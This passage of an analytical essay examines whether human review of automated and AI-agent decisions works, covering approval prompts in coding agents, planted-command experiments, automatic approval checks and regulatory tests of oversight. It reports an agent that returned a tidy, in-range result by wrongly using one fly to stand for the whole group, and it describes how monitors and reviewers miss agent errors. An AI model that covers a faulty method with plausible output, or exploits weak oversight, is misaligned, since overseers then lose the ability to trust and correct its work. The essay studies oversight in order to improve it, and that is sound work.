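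Unlike Cigna's doctors and the Polish clerks, who decided about strangers, a user who approves an agent's actions is often one of the people a mistake would hurt. That should be a good reason to pay attention, but the prompts can interrupt other work dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the Polish clerks' low override rate, this figure alone doesn't show whether anyone checks, since most of the proposed commands are probably safe. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan is probably easier to follow than a command, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

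To measure what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

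Fatigue can explain only part of this, because even early in a session the testers let about five in six dangerous commands through. The test put none of their own files at risk, so people at their own computers may well be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts.

Programmers' own accounts are somewhat more favourable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about approval prompts. Forty-eight per cent said they read the prompts carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

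People outside the software industry also approve many of an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, as when 30 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But twelve let it read recent bank transactions, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

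Another group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked them about.

### What a careful reader cannot see

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a permission prompt whose problem a user could not detect just by paying attention. A user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Later the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep back, and nothing in the prompt shows this.

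They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six acceptable and six forbidden actions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
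| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

The better prompts also made people refuse more acceptable actions. Between the first row and the last, wrong approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points and wrong refusals rose by 5.8. The last prompt would therefore cause more errors in total than the first if fewer than about one action in six were forbidden, as is surely the case in ordinary use. It could still be the better choice, because a wrong refusal usually wastes only a little time, while a wrong approval can leak a file, which cannot be undone.

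*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing tools, finds that the most common approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, is also among the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

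Having all the information does not guarantee a good review either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required automatic check did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that this check covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it and question the agent.

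Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71. In one task, the code ignored refunds on a member's bill instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

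The share of defects fixed ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to programming in general. The gap between people's effort and their success is more informative, and a clearer display may not close it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

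### The right number from one fly

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, argue that putting a person in the loop does not amount to oversight. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In their view, effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** users understand what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
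- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- **Control:** they can limit its tools, its data and the actions open to it.
- **Intervention:** they can stop, correct or undo its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button helps little if the user cannot tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh find that developers focus on intervention and, to a lesser extent, control. It is easier to build a confirmation prompt than to give users a usable account of what the agent has done.

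One of the laboratory's tasks shows what a user can miss. The researchers had filmed fruit flies while a light went on and off, and software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent delivered a tidy file with figures inside the permitted margin, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded.

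They checked its steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others. The answer was right because that fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly, and it ignored the differences between flies that made the comparison scientifically meaningful.

Approval prompts would probably not have exposed this fault, because reading a data file and calculating an average are harmless actions. The researchers found it because they were testing the agent and knew how the analysis should go. A scientist who only wanted the result might have checked only the output file. The fieldwork cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that checking an agent's output and approving its actions can both miss a faulty method.

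Reviewing an agent's steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling more than 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A well-chosen cue can save much of that reading. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the lead researcher used the fact that a fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks. He plotted their movements and could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone wrong at an early stage.

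### A click or an informed decision

As with the signatures at Cigna, clicking without reading is means-ends decoupling if the rule requires only a click, and policy-practice decoupling if it requires informed consent. Developers can leave it unclear which rule applies. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT, it told users "you're always in control", partly on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions. The procedure it described requires a click, but users would have control only if they made an informed decision.

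The user in the invoice example could read the whole prompt, approve it in good faith and still send the forbidden data, even if they had promised to consider each action carefully. This is means-ends decoupling under either rule, as are most of the failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

Anthropic's testers are harder to classify. The drop in refusals over a session suggests that some of them stopped reading. But a tester who read the dangerous command without understanding it would also have approved it, and the study did not record which testers had read it.

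### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts and stop the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Newcomers interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with about 9 per cent for experienced users. Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that a legal duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

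If Anthropic is right, these users have given up the formal procedure but are serving its purpose better, which would be the reverse of means-ends decoupling. This is plausible because someone who follows the work as a whole may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, which is rarely apparent from a single command. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

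Interruptions may also have risen for less encouraging reasons. A user who approves each step can object at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, so more interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in its sample, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are sensible reasons to interrupt, but they don't show that users were stopping harmful actions. A better test would be to plant a dangerous action in sessions without approval prompts and count how many users stopped it in time.

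Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. An interruption may also come too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic had its model classify nearly a million individual actions by agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that estimate is roughly right, users could supervise most of an agent's work by watching and correcting it, and keep approval prompts for the few irreversible actions.

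### Automatic checks and the user's responsibility

Developers have begun to let software approve many of the actions that users would otherwise review. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a mode for Codex in which a second agent reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often in this mode. On 14 August, Anthropic began making a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to its ordinary permission prompts.

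Anthropic's main argument is that the automatic check does better than people. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89 per cent. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial motive, since it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25 per cent more pieces of work.

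The check sometimes misjudges what the user has agreed to, which the user could settle at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

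Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term for people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented. An automatic check could make this worse, because the user no longer sees even the command but may still have to answer for the result.

Approval prompts do not protect users from blame either. A user who approves a command they cannot interpret gains no real influence over it and leaves a record of having agreed. When software approves the action instead, the user is harder to blame for the approval because they clearly did not give it. This does not settle whether the developer, the employer or the user should answer for the damage.

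Passi and Singh want developers and employers to share responsibility. Developers should make it easy to trace a result to the steps that produced it. Employers should give the people who oversee agents time, training and the authority to halt them, and should secure access to the agents' records before anything goes wrong. Without those records, an employee whose agent deleted the wrong files might have to explain a decision that no person had seen.

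## How to tell the two forms apart in human review

An approval log for an AI agent, like a stack of signed insurance refusals, shows that somebody was present when a decision went through. Determining whether the review did not happen or happened but did not work requires more evidence and a close reading of what the policy required the reviewer to do.

| Case | What the policy required | What reviewers did | What difference it made | Form that fits |
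|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's refusals | A medical director decides | Reportedly signed in batches, at 1.2 seconds each | Probably very little | Policy-practice, if the allegations are true |
| Uber's permanent closures for fraud | Two employees investigate and agree | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible to say |
| Polish job centres | Clerks hold an interview and may change the profile | Held short interviews, changed about 0.6% of profiles in 2014 | Little through open changes | Means-ends for profiling as a whole, unclear for the clerks' check |
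| European hiring and lending experiment | A professional makes the final choice | Mostly disregarded the advice | The software's bias still shifted their choices | Means-ends, if the human choice is there to prevent discrimination |
| Danish recruiters | Recruiters choose whom to contact | Picked from the software's list and searched for others | Women's relative chances rose from 0.710 to 0.791 | Neither, on this measure |
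| Allegheny County | Screeners weigh the score with other information | Often departed from the score | Smaller racial gap than the score alone, effect on safety unknown | Neither shown |
| Dane County | The judge decides after seeing a recommendation | Departed from it in about 24% of cases | Less needless bail than the formula alone, no clear gain from seeing the score | Neither for keeping the judge, means-ends for supplying the score (interim data) |
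| Claude Code testers | Users approve or refuse each prompted action | 13.6% refused a planted dangerous command | Most planted commands got through | Means-ends if a click is enough, otherwise unclear |

Most of these verdicts are conditional. For Cigna's doctors and the agents' users, the verdict depends largely on what counts as a decision or an approval. Uber never produced the evidence needed for a firm verdict. In Poland, nobody could say what a correct profile was, so it was impossible to tell whether a more active clerk would have improved one. The firmest verdicts come from Dane County and the experiments, where researchers used randomisation or already knew the right answer.

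### What the wording decides

As the Cigna case showed, a doctor's one-second click breaks a rule that requires individual judgement but satisfies one that requires a sign-off, and the patient is unprotected in both cases.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, help explain how a sign-off can be compulsory but empty. They classify human involvement by what would happen without the person. A person is a "gate" if the process stops until they act, and a "switch" if it runs by default but they can step in to redirect it. Someone who gives a mandatory sign-off is a gate, "however routine" the signature. Cigna's refusals would presumably have stopped if all its doctors had been away, but that doesn't show whether the doctors read anything. Baum and Laux therefore treat the oversight that statutes demand separately, as something that depends on whether the person is prepared and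 able to intervene effectively.

The same reviewer may also be subject to different written rules. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a tool that marks job applicants red, amber or green. A manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. This is policy-practice decoupling because it breaks the employer's instruction.

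If the training had told the manager to read the green applications and reject the red ones, rejecting the red ones at a glance would have been following instructions. The ICO would presumably still call those rejections solely automated, because its test is whether a person really considered the outcome. The manager would then have complied with the employer's policy, but the employer would have broken the law's conditions for automated decisions. Anyone diagnosing decoupling therefore has to specify whether they are comparing practice with the employer's policy or with the law.

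An employer can turn policy-practice decoupling into means-ends decoupling by rewriting its policy. If reviewers never open the files, the employer can change the rule from "consider each file" to "approve each refusal". The reviewers then comply without changing what they do, and applicants are no better off. A fall in recorded breaches after such a revision is therefore very weak evidence that review has improved.

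A definition can cause the opposite problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. If a policy required oversight in this sense, means-ends decoupling would be impossible by definition, because a review that improved nothing would not comply with the policy. A caseworker who spent an hour on every file but lacked the information to see the errors would be in breach, just like one who never opened a file. The definition is sensible as an aim, but anyone choosing a remedy needs to distinguish these two caseworkers, so a policy should describe the required activity separately from the expected result.

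### Three questions in order

Once the text and its stated goal are settled, the diagnosis comes down to three questions:

1. Did the prescribed review happen?
2. Did it change decisions?
3. Did the changes serve the goal?

A case is policy-practice decoupling if the review did not happen, and means-ends decoupling if it happened but did not bring the goal any nearer. A lack of progress toward the goal does not by itself show means-ends decoupling, because there may have been nothing to correct.

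The second question also applies mainly to error correction, since a review can provide a hearing or make someone answerable without changing any decision.

Logs are the obvious evidence for the first question. They can show which documents a reviewer opened, for how long, and whether the notes mention anything that was not already in the software's output. A very short review time can rule out a real review, as the Cigna figures showed, but a long one doesn't prove that a real review took place. Workload targets are also evidence. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared tax records with the earnings welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for checking the resulting debt notices, but investigators found that many employees processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. An investigator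 can divide the working day by the daily target to find how much time staff had for each notice.

Often the answer to the first question is "sometimes". Comparing the files that reviewers read with those they skipped is then tempting but unreliable, because reviewers probably read the ones that look odd. A better test is to choose some cases at random and make sure that reviewers follow the policy to the letter on those, with the full file and all the time it promises. If they catch many more errors than usual, the review works and people have not been doing it. If they catch no more than before, enforcing the policy everywhere would cost money for nothing. (People try harder when they know they are in a trial, so the disappointing result is the more trustworthy one.)

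### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest evidence to collect on the second question is the number of overrides. According to EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. EDPS says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was, but we cannot answer them from this figure alone.

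To see why, let *e* be the share of wrong outputs, as before, *c* the catch rate among them and *f* the false override rate among the correct ones. As shares of all outputs,

overrides = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

remaining errors = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Two hypothetical offices each handle 10,000 cases. In the first, *e* is 5 per cent, *c* is 19 per cent and *f* is 1 per cent. In the second, *e* is 0.5 per cent, *c* is 80 per cent and *f* is zero.

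| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 500 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 95 | 40 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers spoil | 95 | 0 |
| Overrides | 190 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 500 | 10 |

The second office's reviewers do more good than the first office's, although they override only 0.4 per cent of outputs, compared with 1.9 per cent at the first. They remove 40 errors, while the first office's reviewers make 190 changes and leave as many errors as they found. An inspector who compared override rates would therefore prefer the first office. The second office also starts with fewer errors because it has better software.

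The override rate, *r*, is still useful if an independent check establishes the system's error rate, *e*. Reviewers must override the system to correct an error, so the catch rate is at most *r*/*e*. In the first office, this ceiling is 38 per cent. If VioGén were wrong in one case in ten (an invented figure), officers who departed from it in 5 per cent of cases could have caught at most half of its mistakes.

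When an output is simply right or wrong and an override reverses it, there is another shortcut. The net number of errors removed equals the overrides that were right minus those that were wrong. If *p* is the share of overrides that were right, this comes to

overrides × (2*p* − 1).

So review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. An auditor can check whether the first office's review reduces errors overall by rechecking only the 190 overridden files. The auditor won't learn from this how many errors the reviewers missed, because those are among the 9,810 outputs they accepted.

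### Planting errors, deciding twice and withholding review

The catch rate is hard to measure when real errors are rare. In the second office, 10,000 cases contain only 50 of them, and nobody knows which they are. The office can instead plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long done this with Threat Image Projection, which EDPS recommends as a model. At unpredictable moments, the system shows a fictional weapon in the X-ray image of a bag, then tells the screener at once whether they spotted it. If an office plants 50 wrong outputs and reviewers catch 40, the true catch rate probably lies between about 67 and 89 per cent. Somebody must intercept the planted decisions before they reach a real applicant.

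A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error, so the test also has to include outputs known to be correct. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than the system's own. To detect this, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the miss rate on independently seeded ones. If reviewers miss 60 per cent of the system's own errors and 20 per cent of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test greatly overstates how well they catch the system's errors. Ghanem devised the measure for AI models that check other models' code, but he argues that people lose independence in a similar way when they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

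To find the real errors that reviewers missed, an office can have a second person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. EDPS describes such parallel decisions as one version of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that they keep the first judgement from influencing the second. The office can use the sample to estimate *e*, *c* and *f* together. This is expensive if errors are rare, since 1,000 cases from the second office would contain about five errors. The second reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the first. If a case has no correct answer, as with a Polish profile, a second decision measures only whether two clerks agree.

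An organisation could also withhold review at random and compare outcomes in reviewed and unreviewed cases. The Dane County researchers randomised whether the judge saw a score, whereas this would randomise whether a person took part at all. The comparison would capture the errors reviewers introduce as well as those they remove. But by the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the error rate from 5 to 4 per cent takes about 6,700 cases in each group. The method may be acceptable for small refunds. For refusals of medical treatment, the law may guarantee every patient a reviewer, and withholding one could do serious harm.

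### The same distinction in evaluation and auditing

Around 1970, the American evaluators Edward Suchman and Carol Weiss made a similar distinction for social programmes. They separated failure to carry out a programme from failure of the theory behind it, now usually called implementation failure and theory failure. Suppose a school promises struggling readers a tutor twice a week. If the tutors come once a month, poor test scores don't show that tutoring fails. If they come as planned and the scores still don't rise, the idea was wrong, at least for those pupils. Evaluators therefore measure how faithfully staff delivered a programme before they interpret its results.

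They also break a programme's theory into steps, which is useful when review happens but fails. For a reviewer to correct an error, the evidence has to be available, the reviewer has to recognise what it means and then object, and the objection has to change the decision. In the invoice experiment, the evidence was missing from the plain prompts. The crowdworkers who misjudged emissions figures had the table but did not know the accounting rules. The Polish clerks who doubted profiles but let them through did not object.

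Auditors of American listed companies work under AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It covers internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a manager must compare payments with invoices each month. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, for instance because the manager skips the comparison. A deficiency in design exists when the control would not reliably meet its objective even if everyone followed it, for instance because the employee who makes the payments could also write the invoices.

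The match with decoupling is close but imperfect. Under AS 2201, a control also has a deficiency in operation when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. A diligent but unqualified reviewer, however, would usually be a case of means-ends decoupling, unless the policy required a qualified one. The auditors' approach has the practical advantage that, if a policy states what a reviewer must know, an inspector can check whether reviewers know it long before anyone has measured a catch rate.

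Auditors can also find a design deficiency before anything goes wrong. They read the control, assume everyone follows it, and ask whether it would meet its objective. They could have found the deficiency in the invoice experiment's plain prompt with this check alone.

### What regulators ask organisations to show

Recent guidance on human review sets three kinds of requirements. Some concern the reviewer's capacity, such as training and authority. Others concern activity and call for evidence that someone considered the case. Only a few concern the effect of the review.

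The UK's approach is mainly about reviewers' capacity and activity. Its revised rules on automated decisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*), treat a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. The ICO asks whether a person with the authority, discretion and competence to alter the outcome could really influence it before it applied, or merely passed on the system's result. Most of the employers it consulted thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates. In the ICO's example of sufficient involvement, a recruiter goes through every score, profile and CV before deciding. The recruiter need not have disagreed with the tool or chosen better than it would have.

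That is reasonable for a law about whether a person took part. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system only if they also could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO's updated draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), went out for consultation on 31 March. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

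The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) goes further towards testing whether review works. The consultation draft of its guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), includes a long list of questions about workload, training and authority. It also suggests counting overrides as a starting point for further investigation, and proposes "mystery shopping", in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice.

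The draft makes two other suggestions that are just as informative. Reviewers could regularly decide cases without the algorithm, to show how they decide unaided. An organisation could also add randomly chosen people whom the algorithm had not flagged to the cases under review. If reviewers did not know which were which and found fraud equally often in both groups, either the flags or the reviews would be useless for detecting fraud. The draft is advisory, and the authority says that not every question will suit every process. The final guide followed in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guide requires continuing monitoring with metrics that include override rates.

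The EDPS asks most directly that human review be effective. It defines good oversight by its results, says that empirical evidence must drive the design of review, and recommends regular external audits of how much operators depend on the system. It also endorses publishing the results of tests of human oversight. But its paper offers no legal interpretation, so an institution would not break any rule merely by ignoring this advice.

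Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims for an effect, to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", but it mostly requires capacity. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. Nobody has to show that they ever prevented a harm. The one clear requirement of activity is that, for most uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027.

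An organisation could therefore satisfy both the British test and Article 14 with conscientious reviewers who don't improve decisions. Lawmakers have some excuse for not requiring evidence of improvement, since measuring it is expensive and may be impossible for decisions with no correct answer. A duty to consider each case also has some value because it gives the person affected a hearing, whatever its effect on accuracy. But Article 14 exists to prevent harm, and if nobody measures how much harm review prevents, means-ends decoupling will go unnoticed.

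Companies may not measure it voluntarily either. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. Their employers rewarded measurable results from frequent product launches, but the benefits of ethical interventions were hard to quantify. A good reviewer has the same problem, because the result of their work is a harm that didn't happen. A seeded-error test would at least give them a measurable result to show.

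### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approach the problem from the reviewer's side. Taking the reduction of risk as the main purpose of oversight, they argue that a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition.
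- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars might be too dull for anyone to manage this.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

These conditions correspond only roughly to the two forms of decoupling. A reviewer without causal power or epistemic access can follow a policy faithfully and achieve nothing, which is means-ends decoupling. A reviewer who cannot concentrate, or whose employer rewards speed, is more likely to skip the review, which is policy-practice decoupling. But a lack of fitting intentions can lead to either form. The Robodebt staff had targets that discouraged checking, while a reviewer who shares a system's bias might read every file carefully and still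 approve the biased result.

The conditions are hard to refute, because "enough" knowledge means enough to achieve the objective. If a willing, attentive and powerful reviewer still fails, one can always conclude that the reviewer did not know enough. The conditions therefore do little to predict which reviewers will succeed, but they are a good list of things to check after a review has failed. EDPS adopts them with one change, replacing self-control with "agency", the freedom to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the reviewer's concentration to the employer's attitude.

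*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, July 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It proposes that organisations track the average review time, the detection rate for seeded errors, and how often reviewers override the system or escalate a case. It warns that a high approval rate may mean either that the model is good or that the review is ceremonial. The term also covers reviewers who work hard but miss the errors, although this problem needs a different remedy.

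Ghanem's indicators include some of the same measures, but he also wants organisations to test periodically how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. Comparing this figure with their catch rate in the ordinary queue would be a good way to distinguish inability from neglect. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent unaided and 20 per cent in the queue can do the job, but something about the queue prevents them. If they catch 20 per cent in both settings, more time or stricter supervision is unlikely to help.

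He is less convincing when he says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a batch of 100 outputs has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no errors, so a perfect reviewer would often have nothing to override. An operator who never overrides over thousands of cases is certainly missing errors, but may still have read every case. Neither paper reports new data, so nobody yet knows how well these indicators work together in practice.

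### Matching the remedy to the failure

If reviewers are not carrying out a sound policy, the remedy is to make it possible for them to follow it and then expect them to do so. This may mean fewer cases per person, access to the files, and an end to targets that reward speed. Logs can show whether reviewers' practice has changed. Discipline is appropriate only if reviewers had the time and means to do the job. If managers designed the shortcut, as former executives said of Cigna, the managers need supervising.

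Fixing means-ends decoupling requires changing the review itself. Reviewers may need different information, or they may need to record their own judgement before they see the system's. EDPS cites research in which training that exposed people directly to a system's failures reduced automation bias. If reviewers cannot do better than the system, the money may be better spent on improving the system or making appeals easier. Sometimes the right remedy is to stop using the review, at least for correcting errors. An organization that does this should say so openly, because customers may have relied on the review and it may still give them a hearing.

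Ghanem suggests another option for high volumes, in which people set limits on what software may do, keep the power to halt it, and closely examine a sample of its actions afterwards. He predicts that this would catch more errors than asking people to approve every action, though he has not tested it. EDPS points out that a person whose case falls outside the sample may suffer an error that nobody sees, and that even sampled decisions have usually taken effect by the time anyone reviews them. Sampling suits actions that are easy to undo much better than it suits refusals of treatment.

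If the answers to all three questions are favourable, the organisation should leave the review alone. Because the second office's reviewers overrode only 40 of 10,000 cases, they could easily face demands to show more independence, which would probably make their reviews worse.

### Review times and override quotas

That danger is an instance of Wijen's trade-off, in which strict rules secure compliance but can make the intended result harder to achieve. For example, a rule requiring at least five minutes per file would prevent signing in batches, and an inspector could verify compliance from a log. But a reviewer could still leave a file open without reading it, and 96 files would fill an eight-hour day, whatever they contained. If 90 of them were simple enough to settle in a minute each, a reviewer without the rule could spend 65 minutes on each of the other six. Under the rule, those six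 would get only five minutes each.

The Dutch authority's draft says there is no ideal review time, because it depends on the context. Kasneci and Kasneci propose "minimum review budgets" for safety-critical decisions. If such a budget applied to a whole queue, it would guarantee enough staff hours and let reviewers decide which files deserve them. It would be somewhat easier to abuse than a minimum for each file, since a low average could hide many files that nobody had read.

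Override quotas would do more damage. Suppose a regulator, suspicious of the second office, required its reviewers to change 2 per cent of outputs. They would have to change 200 of the 10,000 outputs, although only 50 were wrong. If they still corrected 40 errors, they would have to make 160 correct outputs wrong to fill the quota, leaving 170 errors, compared with 50 without any review. The guidance described above stops short of quotas, but once an organisation reports its override rate to a regulator, managers may start aiming for a rate that looks respectable.

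An informal limit on overrides is the more familiar problem. EDPS reports that some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. In the first office, a limit of 1 per cent would allow at most 100 changes, so at least 400 of the 500 errors would remain even if reviewers made no mistakes. The Dutch authority warns that even without an explicit limit, monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm.

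Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suspects that the trade-off extends to AI regulation in general. He argues that as formal requirements multiply, organisations spread authority across compliance, legal and technical departments until nobody can intervene effectively. He presents this as a hypothesis and offers no data. A more modest version seems likely for human review, in which documenting a review leaves the reviewer less time to examine the file.

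A target based on seeded errors would distort the work less, because reviewers would struggle to catch them consistently without examining the cases. It would still need a matching limit on false overrides, or reviewers would protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the seeded cases. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases confidential and replacing them regularly, so someone has to keep inventing errors as plausible as the system's own.
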